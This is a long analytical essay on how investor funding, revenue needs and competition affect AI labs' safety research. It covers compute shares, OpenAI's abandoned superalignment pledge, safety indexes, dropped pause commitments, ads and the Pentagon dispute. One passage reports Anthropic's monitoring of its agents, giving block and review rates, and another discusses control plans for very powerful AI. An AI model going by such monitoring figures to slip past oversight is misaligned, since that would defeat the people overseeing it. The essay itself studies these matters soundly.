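A lab that runs short of cash is most likely to cut work that brings in no revenue, including much of its safety work (research and testing to make AI systems controllable and hard to misuse). This work mostly benefits outsiders, so a lab's owners have a reason to underfund it even in good years. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that safety research has high upfront costs, that competitors can use the results, and that the race for market share distorts how labs divide their research money.

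All of this applies to Google and Meta as much as to OpenAI and Anthropic. Comparing what each company devotes to safety work would show whether investors make the problem worse, but no two labs publish comparable figures.

### What outsiders can count

An outsider could measure a lab's safety work by its staff, spending, computing, published research or pre-release tests. Staff counts depend on how each lab describes its jobs. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it easier to sell, so one lab may call this work safety research while another calls it product development. Parmy Olson had to estimate when she compared spending on safety roles with spending on more powerful models. The $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025 covers both safety and product development, and the accounts of Google and Meta combine their AI labs with much larger businesses.

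Published research probably makes labs look more devoted to safety than they are. A lab has commercial reasons to keep a better training method secret but few reasons to hide a safety result, so safety makes up a larger share of its published research than of its total research. Counting safety tests can also mislead, because a lab can run many tests and still release a model that does badly on them.

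In September 2026, Anthropic described computing power as one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The company also published an estimate that safety work used 6 percent of AI research compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research led by AI rather than by people used about 12 percent that week.

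The 6 percent is a share of research computing, which excludes the chips that serve customers. It also comes from a single week, and a large training run that week would have lowered it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model. For example, a researcher who studies the internal workings of an existing model may need a lot of time but few chips.

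This figure would be hard to compare with another lab's, because the other lab might count routine work on making a model follow instructions as safety, or might have far more computing power to divide. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Five percent of OpenAI's computing power could be more than half of a small lab's.

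Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a common method in which every company would log each job it runs and the chip-hours it uses. They think companies with a reason to cheat could defeat the basic version, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to catch a lab that broke a promise to cut capability research, the work of making models more powerful, from 66 percent of its computing to 20 percent, but the error could still be as large as the total Anthropic reports for safety.

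### Where more computing for safety should come from

The economist Li Gan took up a related question. If a lab did more safety research, should the computing come from its customers or from its capability research? Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing three ways:

x + s + i = 1

The lab's share for capability research, x, starts at 50 percent, its share for safety research, s, at 5 percent, and the share that serves customers, i, at 45 percent. A regulator wants to make a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI, as unlikely as possible. The regulator may reduce service to customers only by a limited amount and may not delay any advance by more than a year.

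If the computing for safety work is taken from customers, new capabilities still arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. Taking it from capability research delays every advance, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one but also means the world lives longer with each dangerous model. Customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when capability research finishes.

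The delay is shorter than one might expect. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of the computing it gets, so a lab that halves its research share still works at 71 percent of its former speed. Its stock of chips keeps growing too, and a program that would have taken 18 months takes about 22. Extra safety computing also has diminishing returns. In the model, half of what safety researchers learn needs no dedicated computing, because they get it from work such as studying models already in use. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent therefore raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth:

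½ × (√2 − 1) = 0.21

Computing for safety work can come from customer service or from capability research. Which one customers lose less by depends on what happens to the research chips at the end. If customers can use nearly all of them at once, they lose more from delay than from giving up some service now. In Gan's main scenario, taking the computing from capability research is better for customers only if they end up with less than 63.5 percent of all computing.

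Gan also finds a second threshold. When capability research takes more than 64 percent of a lab's computing at the start, moving a little of that computing to safety causes so little delay that the safety research should be worthwhile, whatever customers could do with the chips later. The available spending estimates fall on both sides of 64 percent. Gan takes the research and development figures from Epoch AI and calculates the others from Anthropic's prospectus.

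| Lab and period | What the figure covers | Share of spending on computing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research and development | About 75% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Research and development | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Research and development | About 60% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Everything except paying customers | At least 62% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Everything except paying customers | At least 73% |

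Gan concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety research by slowing its capability research, because its figure of 73 percent is above the 64 percent threshold. Anthropic's customers already want more computing than it can supply. In 2025, Anthropic's figure was 62 percent, just below the threshold, and OpenAI's was well below it. At those levels, customers would be the cheaper source if they could use the freed chips.

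The 73 percent is not the share that Anthropic spends on safety. It is what remains after subtracting the computing that serves paying customers, and it includes training the next Claude, experiments, employees' own use of the models and people who use Claude for free. Safety research is a small part of it. Even if the whole 73 percent were research, safety's 6 percent of that would come to

0.06 × 0.73 = 0.044

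or 4.4 percent of the company's computing. This is a rough figure, since it combines one week's chip use with six months of spending. The 73 percent also overstates capability research. If free users, internal use and safety together took more than 9 percentage points of it, capability research could be below 64 percent, and Gan acknowledges that this is possible.

The model's other results depend heavily on its assumptions. Gan takes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats the number as a judgment rather than an estimate. In the model, raising safety's share of computing to about 15 percent by taking it from customer service lowers the chance to 58 percent. Giving safety more than a third of the computing at first and less later lowers it to 51 percent. But a different assumption about how quickly extra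 service loses its value to customers can reverse the answer about where safety's computing should come from.

Gan's reading of the prospectus is more useful for judging investors. Anthropic seems to sell less computing power than customers would buy, to keep more for research. Investors who cared only about this quarter's revenue would want it to sell more. So within Anthropic, safety research competes for chips mainly with work on the next model. Investors may want that model, but any company that feared falling behind would want it too.

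### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a safety team under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike to find ways to control AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI called this work superalignment and pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it did not grow with the company. Suppose OpenAI's computing doubled every year, to choose a simple rate. After four years it would have 16 times as much, and a fifth of the original amount would be

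0.20 / 16 = 0.0125

or 1.25 percent of the new total. The pledge was also a share of all OpenAI's computing at one date, whereas Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research computing in one week, so it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI had promised three times as much as Anthropic gives.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had not kept the promise, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike had resigned earlier that month. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Miles Brundage left that October, and OpenAI closed the team he led, which worked on preparing for AGI.

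Leike's complaint about products suggests that OpenAI was using the chips to serve customers and keep up with competitors. No public account describes an investor asking OpenAI to deny the team chips. Office politics may also have mattered. Sutskever, the team's most powerful supporter, had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and lost his board seat when Altman returned, so he no longer had much influence. Like PARC, the team depended on a budget that management could change without anyone else's approval.

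Leike soon joined Anthropic, another company that runs on investors' money. He evidently did not think that such funding made serious safety research impossible.

### Teams, grants and disclosures in 2026

Anthropic describes several safety teams in an account of its work last updated in July 2026. Alignment Science studies whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, the Frontier Red Team looks for dangerous abilities, and Safeguards tests the rules on how people may use Claude. Anthropic says it publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it decides whether to keep developing and selling its models given the dangers. It also gives outside researchers free use of Claude and has a program to fund tests that other organizations develop.

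Some of Anthropic's disclosures are unusually specific. In August 2026 its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, made more than a billion decisions on its systems. According to IT之家, an automatic monitor blocked about one action in 47,000. A second monitor reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read the 50 or so most urgent, about one in 2,000. With these figures, outsiders can at least ask whether that is enough, which they can't do when a company says only that it monitors its agents.

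OpenAI does better than Anthropic at testing for risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades the leading AI companies. The institute credits OpenAI with a broader set of tests and a wider range of outside testers, and notes that it regularly reports on people who misuse its models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the dangers of new models, but the company's leaders can override it. The institute advised removing that power.

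OpenAI has also promised far more money to outsiders. It announced $10 million in grants for superalignment research in December 2023. When it restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation committed $25 billion to health research and protecting society from AI's risks. The foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, so it can give away more when investors bid up the price. PARC and Bell Labs had no equivalent. But a crash in AI stocks could leave grants for safety research short of money at a time when labs might also be cutting their own safety teams.

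### Grades for labs with and without a parent

The index also allows a comparison with labs owned by a parent company. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so it is not a neutral observer. It gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, under 37 headings in six areas, using public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Seven AI researchers and governance experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, choosing their own weights for the evidence. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

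The scores below come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and the letter grades from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

| Company | Main source of money | Place and grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside investors | 1st, C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Outside investors | 2nd, C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 3rd, C (2.01) |
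| Meta | Meta's advertising revenue | 4th, passed with a lower score than Google DeepMind |
| xAI | SpaceX, its parent since February 2026 | 7th, F |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it | 8th, F |
| Mistral | Outside investors | 9th, F |

The grades do not follow the type of funding. Labs that depend on outside investors came first, second and last, while Google's and Meta's labs came third and fourth. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud took the two places between fourth and last. Anthropic and OpenAI were 0.38 points apart, more than the 0.27 points between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta had also climbed two places since the previous index, although the source of its research funding had not changed.

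But nine companies are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the experts knew which company they were grading. The index also rewards companies for publishing their policies, and Meta and Google could be spending more on safety than they disclose. eWeek warns that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use.

The industry's weakest area was what the institute calls existential safety, meaning companies' plans for keeping very powerful AI under control. No company scored higher than a C− in this area. Fortune (2025) reported that the grades had all been Ds and Fs six months earlier.

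The reviewers' comments on Google and Meta are evidence against the idea that a rich parent company protects safety staff. They couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They thought Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy, but that it lost much of its value because the company enforced an agreement that stops people from criticizing it. They made a similar complaint about OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. At all three companies, people responsible for safety depend on managers who also want to release products, and advertising revenue has not removed that conflict at Google or Meta.

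### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 "implicitly" required the company to "temporarily pause training" if its models became dangerous faster than it could develop safeguards. A pause would probably have been expensive, but, as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out, Anthropic reserved the right to change its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

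On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the promise. The new policy lists nonbinding safety goals and provides for regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside expert review. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". The Centre for the Governance of AI largely accepted the change. It noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in use, and it considered an honest policy better than a promise the company would not keep.

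*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* blames investors for the loosening of Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic raised about $30 billion in the same month, at a valuation that assumed very fast growth, and a company that stopped training new models could not grow that fast. The essay adds that Anthropic also loosened the policy in October 2024, and that its valuation was higher each time. SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the 2024 change and to 1.7 a year later, while investors kept paying more for the shares.

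The timing proves little, because Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that almost any change of policy would have come at a higher one. Other companies provide a better test. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, and that some of the four companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Pressure from new investors could explain the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI, but not those at Google DeepMind and Meta, which do not need venture capital. Competition explains all four, because the companies face the same competitors.

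Anthropic's own beliefs may have pushed it in the same direction. If a careful lab belongs at the frontier because others will go there anyway, it should never pause alone and let them take the lead. The 2023 promise conflicted with this belief from the start, and the conflict became harder to ignore as the models approached the level at which Anthropic might have had to stop.

Investors still affect how much a pause would cost. Google could hold back a model and rely on advertising revenue, while Anthropic would still owe its cloud suppliers billions of dollars a year. A lab would also gain less from a pause than from other costly decisions. The public could see Anthropic refuse the Pentagon's terms, and some customers admired it for that. But *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that if a lab quietly postponed a training run, nobody outside the lab would notice or reward it.

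Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who served on the index's panel, criticizes the whole industry more harshly. He says companies once promised to release new systems only with adequate safety measures and now plan to release them even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

### Slowing down only with others

Anthropic still says it wants to slow down if others do too. In July 2026, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to slow the automation of AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatures at publication, including Dario Amodei's, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September.

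Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Its pace so far is consistent with that reading. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR's researchers thought much of the speedup came from AI helping with the research. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research work in February 2026 and about 26 percent in August.

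Anthropic's offer to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing of the company until everyone else agrees, so the offer alone cannot show how sincere Anthropic is. Anthropic gave slightly stronger evidence by publishing research measurements that outsiders could later use to check whether it had slowed down. It said it would expect those measurements to change if the industry coordinated. Anthropic could strengthen the evidence by supporting a law that capped its own capability research before its competitors had accepted the same limit.

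The letter's signatures suggest that the problem extends beyond investor-financed labs. Employees of Google and Meta also asked for government help, although their companies had the money to wait. Those companies lack the freedom AT&T had to delay a technology without a competitor selling it first.

The government has so far asked for less than the letter's signers wanted. In September six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitor their models, use independent auditors and have a board committee oversee the results. Gan notes that the accord does not require them to devote any computing power to safety research.

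### What outside evaluators may see

Anthropic let outsiders examine its work much more closely during 2026. Early in the year, METR reviewed the company's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. The model had already done so well on most of the relevant tests that they were no longer informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

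METR examined internal data and interviewed employees from mid-August to late October. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company will give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

Anthropic controlled how much of the evidence the public could read. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also reported that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore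 have to trust METR's judgment about evidence that METR itself found hard to interpret.

Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. This makes METR less dependent on the companies it evaluates than an auditor they pay, but it still needs their permission to examine their models.

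Under similar agreements OpenAI made in November, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work inside the company on an agreed set of questions. They decide what to publish, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

Anthropic said it made its cuts to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A lab inside Google would also worry about helping rivals. If the reason is sincere, it also serves safety, since helping competitors move faster would make a slowdown harder. Investors could also have wanted the review, because an outside check reassures people who are about to buy shares, and METR published its findings two weeks before Anthropic priced its shares. Giving METR access was a very small sacrifice compared with a pause, so competition, safety and reassuring investors are all possible motives for it.

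METR's main finding did not put those motives in conflict. People worried about losing control of AI could take it as a warning that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as a year before, and buyers of Anthropic's shares could take it as good news. Anthropic would face a harder choice if evaluators found a danger that warranted delaying a profitable model.

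## How far the need for revenue sets the agenda

A lab that delays a profitable model still has to pay its computing suppliers. For example, Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that if Anthropic buys less from Google than it promised, it has to pay for the shortfall.

A hypothetical lab spends $60 of every $100 in revenue on computing and $30 on everything else, leaving $10 in profit. If its revenue fell by a fifth, its profit or loss would depend on whether its computing bill also fell.

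| | Revenue of $100 | Revenue of $80, flexible computing bill | Revenue of $80, fixed computing bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $60 | $48 | $60 |
| Other costs | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Profit or loss | $10 | $2 | −$10 |

When its revenue fell short of its costs, a Bell telephone company could ask its state commission for higher rates. An investor-financed lab in the same position has to find more customers, charge them more, raise capital or spend less on research.

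Finding customers is the most attractive choice. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing for its customers, about 15 cents of each dollar they paid. The other 85 cents could go toward fixed costs and the next model. A research project that brings in no customers has to compete for that money.

Higher prices are harder to get. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies going through "sticker shock" over AI in June, and Sam Altman told CNBC that concern about its cost was the fairest criticism of AI so far. Anthropic has warned investors that it may have to cut its prices. In *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, however, the research firm Forrester expected it to raise them, because it thought Anthropic was still charging less for some of its service than it cost to provide,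 and that shareholders would not put up with this for long.

Raising capital only postpones the problem, because each new valuation assumes further growth:

V = m × S

A company's value equals its yearly sales multiplied by the number of dollars investors will pay for each dollar of sales. After its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion, or 16 times its annualized revenue of $81 billion. Investors usually pay a lower multiple once growth slows. If the multiple fell to 8 over five years, sales would have to double just to maintain the company's value, and more than triple to give shareholders a return of 10 percent a year.

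"We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, Kahn reports. It also expects its growth rate to decline. But Anthropic's own ambitions created much of the pressure to grow, because it chose to sign these contracts expecting demand to keep rising. It also has enough cash to get through a bad year.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's need for revenue is more urgent because it still loses a lot of money. In May 2024, Altman said at Harvard that he considered advertising a last resort. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults using the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. The test began on February 9.

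OpenAI said ads would let it offer more AI to people who could not or would not pay. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and never let them influence those answers. It also said advertisers would not see users' conversations.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and the Financial Times reported that around 5 percent of them paid. The other 760 million or so cost OpenAI money and brought in no revenue. Ads would have had to earn about $28 a year from each of them to cover the company's 2025 operating loss of $21 billion.

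Zoë Hitzig, an economist who did research at OpenAI, resigned when the company began testing ads in ChatGPT and explained why in the New York Times. She objected that people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs because they thought it had nothing to sell them. She accepted that AI was expensive to run and didn't think ads were wrong in themselves. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules but feared that the company would come under growing pressure to break them, as Facebook had.

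Anthropic announced that Claude would stay free of ads and ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked ads in chatbots. Altman called the commercials dishonest and said that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people. Anthropic gave up little advertising revenue by making this promise, because it had few free users to show ads to. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4 percent of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6 percent for ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

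### OpenAI's orders to concentrate

OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, on September 30, 2025. Altman wrote that it was good to show people new technology along the way and hopefully make some money, given how much computing the company needed. Some OpenAI researchers publicly worried that the app would repeat the mistakes of social media.

Two months later Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to employees. Google had just released Gemini 3, a model that did better than OpenAI's on many tests. He told staff to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization, and postponed work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. Altman put off a source of income to keep the users that advertising would depend on. But OpenAI announced its advertising test less than seven weeks later.

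In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told employees to stop being distracted by "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business customers, according to the Wall Street Journal. She described Anthropic's success with those customers as a wake-up call. Later that month OpenAI said it would close its Sora app, which used a lot of computing power. Disney had agreed in December to license its characters to the app and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, and that deal ended too.

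Both orders followed a competitor's success, first Google's and then Anthropic's, and both moved OpenAI toward what was already selling. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors may have been a second reason to drop a costly product.

The effect on research is harder to see. Jerry Tworek, who led much of OpenAI's work on models that reason step by step, left in January 2026 to pursue kinds of research that he said were hard to do there. The next month, the Financial Times reported that some other departing staff also thought OpenAI was putting ChatGPT ahead of long-term work. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that basic research remained central and still took most of the company's computing. Both accounts could be right, since OpenAI could spend more than ever on research while using most of that money to improve one kind of model.

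### Anthropic's business customers

Anthropic had a narrower business from the start. In 2025 two customers, which it didn't name, each supplied about 12 percent of its revenue. *Anthropic*, an article by the Chinese technology site QbitAI, repeats some investors' guess that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If so, both could easily have switched suppliers, because they also offered their users models from Anthropic's competitors.

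Anthropic has since spread its sales more widely. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's five largest customers account for about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year. The top five's share comes to about $8.3 billion, or $1.7 billion each on average. Losing one of them would therefore cost Anthropic a smaller share of its revenue than losing a top customer would have before, but more money.

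Customers react quickly to a disappointing model. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 percent from the second quarter to the third, which Mowshowitz considered slow for the company. He blamed a period when its models worked less well in practice. Users had disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra had impressed them. He also mentioned a claim that customers use less AI in the summer. If quality was the main cause, Anthropic has a strong reason to assign its best researchers to whatever problem is currently frustrating programmers.

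But coding serves both Anthropic's commercial and scientific aims. A model that writes good software for a bank can also write software for AI research, and Anthropic wants Claude to do more of that research. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic focused on coding because of its customers or would have done so anyway. A project that its scientists badly wanted and its customers didn't would be better evidence, but no such case is public.

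Anthropic's bet on business brought in revenue much faster than the company had planned. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Anthropic had told investors its annualized revenue could reach $70 billion by 2028. It passed that figure by October 2026. Success on this scale gives a lab more money for unprofitable research, but it also raises the growth that shareholders expect and the amount the lab stands to lose if anything interrupts that growth.

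### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic risked such an interruption in February 2026, when it refused terms that the Pentagon demanded. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the dispute from a later court opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons.

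In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. The government held that it could not accept a supplier's restrictions on what the law allowed it to do.

On March 3 Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Hegseth had at first announced a much broader ban, under which no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. That could have closed Anthropic down, because the ban would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply most of its computing and resell its models. The restrictions that took effect cover the military's own use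 of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

The $200 million contract was small, equal to about eight days' revenue at the rate Anthropic was earning at the end of 2025. Anthropic told a court in March that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. It had reason to present the damage as large, since it was asking the court to stop those actions, and its total revenue kept growing very fast. Some customers may still have stayed away. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that in the fall the company still listed the government's attitude toward it as a danger to its sales and reputation.

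OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the deadline. It said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Critics doubted that these limits meant much in a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and OpenAI soon added stronger wording on surveillance. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. Anthropic's refusal therefore disrupted the military's work for some months but did not leave it without AI.

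The courts have reached different results because the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled in August that one designation was illegal and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law for suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data, such as those tied to hostile states, not for a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

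Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He pointed out that in three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed smaller panels that had ruled for the executive branch.

The dispute is good evidence that an investor-financed lab can refuse a powerful customer. Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers and the Pentagon supplied little of its revenue. A lab that earned a third of its income from the military would have lost far more money by taking the same stand.

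### Other revenue that Anthropic refused or kept

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling Claude to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. By Amodei's own later estimate, this lost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue, which would make it a larger sacrifice than the Pentagon contract. But the decision was partly in Anthropic's commercial interest, because it also kept the company's models away from potential competitors.

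In April 2026, Anthropic also announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not offer to the general public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead gave access to a group of companies and organizations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million of free use, so they could fix the flaws first. Anthropic didn't publish an estimate of the sales it lost. It was short of computing power at the time and probably could not have served every customer who wanted the model, so it lost less revenue than the demand might suggest.

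Fried reports that 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules or terms of service. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, roughly ten times the Pentagon contract. Some outside experts think much of it came from distillation, in which a company queries a model an enormous number of times and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has a business reason to stop that, and it may not have identified the customers until after they had paid. But if the share stays the same in later years, now that Anthropic has measured it, investor financing would be a plausible reason.

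Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic downplayed in its prospectus how much it would give up for safety, to sound more like a normal company. Investors do not seem to expect large sacrifices. After Amodei wrote a letter on the safety of frontier AI, the investment firm Wedbush predicted little near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing costs, according to EconoTimes.

### What happened at Google DeepMind

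If AI labs turned to products mainly because of investors, a lab with a rich parent should have been able to resist. Google DeepMind had such a parent and spent years on research that earned nothing, including AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. Its most useful work was AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Google DeepMind released predictions for about 200 million proteins for free, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024.

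Hassabis told the Guardian in August 2025 that he would have liked to keep AI "in the lab for longer" and do more work like AlphaFold. *Do Not Disturb My Circles* (Dubach, 2026) quotes this interview and a later one, in which Hassabis described his ideal as a careful scientific collaboration like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and said it might have taken a decade or two longer to reach AGI. He also said that his lab had systems roughly equivalent to ChatGPT when OpenAI released it in November 2022, but had chosen not to release them.

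Google responded to ChatGPT with its own "code red". In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab, whose job was to build the Gemini models now used across Google's products.

Google also became more secretive. The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff in February 2023 that they could publish work only after it had gone into products. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months and had made approval to publish harder to get. One current researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer design for everyone to use now, as Google had in 2017.

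Dubach argues that Google's money was still there and that Hassabis lost "the institutional focus". He estimates that the computing to train the second version of AlphaFold cost around $1 million, excluding years of salaries and failed attempts. Chatbots could hardly have left a project that cheap short of money, but they could draw away its scientists and its managers' attention. The damage was also partial, since Isomorphic Labs, a company that grew out of DeepMind, has 18 or 19 drug programs, and Google DeepMind has kept publishing work on genes, new materials and nuclear fusion.

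The order of events supports Hassabis's account, though it is a recollection and nobody can check what his lab would have discovered with another ten years of quiet research. Before ChatGPT, neither Google nor Anthropic, which depended on investors, had released its chatbot. Afterward both hurried to sell one. Competition explains that change better than funding does, because their sources of money had not changed.

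Investors were still partly responsible. Google lost its patience and changed its research agenda because of competition from OpenAI, which could train the models behind ChatGPT only because Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it after donations fell short. Investors' money therefore affected research at Google, even though Google didn't need investors.

Funding seems to have made the clearest difference in decisions about advertising. In January 2026, days after OpenAI announced a test of ads in ChatGPT, Hassabis said at Davos that Google had no plans to put ads in its Gemini app. He was surprised that OpenAI had moved so early and suggested that it might need the revenue. Google already sold ads beside the AI answers in its search engine, and those sales let it keep ads out of Gemini while it waited to see how ChatGPT users reacted.

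## Whether charters and trusts can hold investors off

Unlike Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have no search business to support them financially, so they have tried to protect their missions through corporate law. Both give non-investors the power to choose most or all of the directors, who hire the chief executive and approve major decisions.

Investors can press a lab by voting against directors, using terms in their contracts, threatening to stay out of the next funding round, or relying on employees who own shares and want the price to rise. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites a Harvard Law Review article that calls such employees "superstakeholders" because they will care more about profit than about the company's social mission. A company's charter, which sets out its purpose and its owners' rights, can determine who votes, but it can't make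 an investor buy more shares, a supplier forgo a payment or a researcher stay.

### OpenAI's profit cap and the dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit directors who controlled OpenAI's for-profit arm from 2019 chose their own successors. The cap on each investor's earnings, in symbols, was:

P = min(E, kI)

P is the investor's payout, E is what the stake would earn without a cap, I is the sum invested, and k is an agreed multiple, which OpenAI set at 100 for its first investors. If someone invested $10 million and the stake would have earned $3 billion without the cap, the investor could take $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion.

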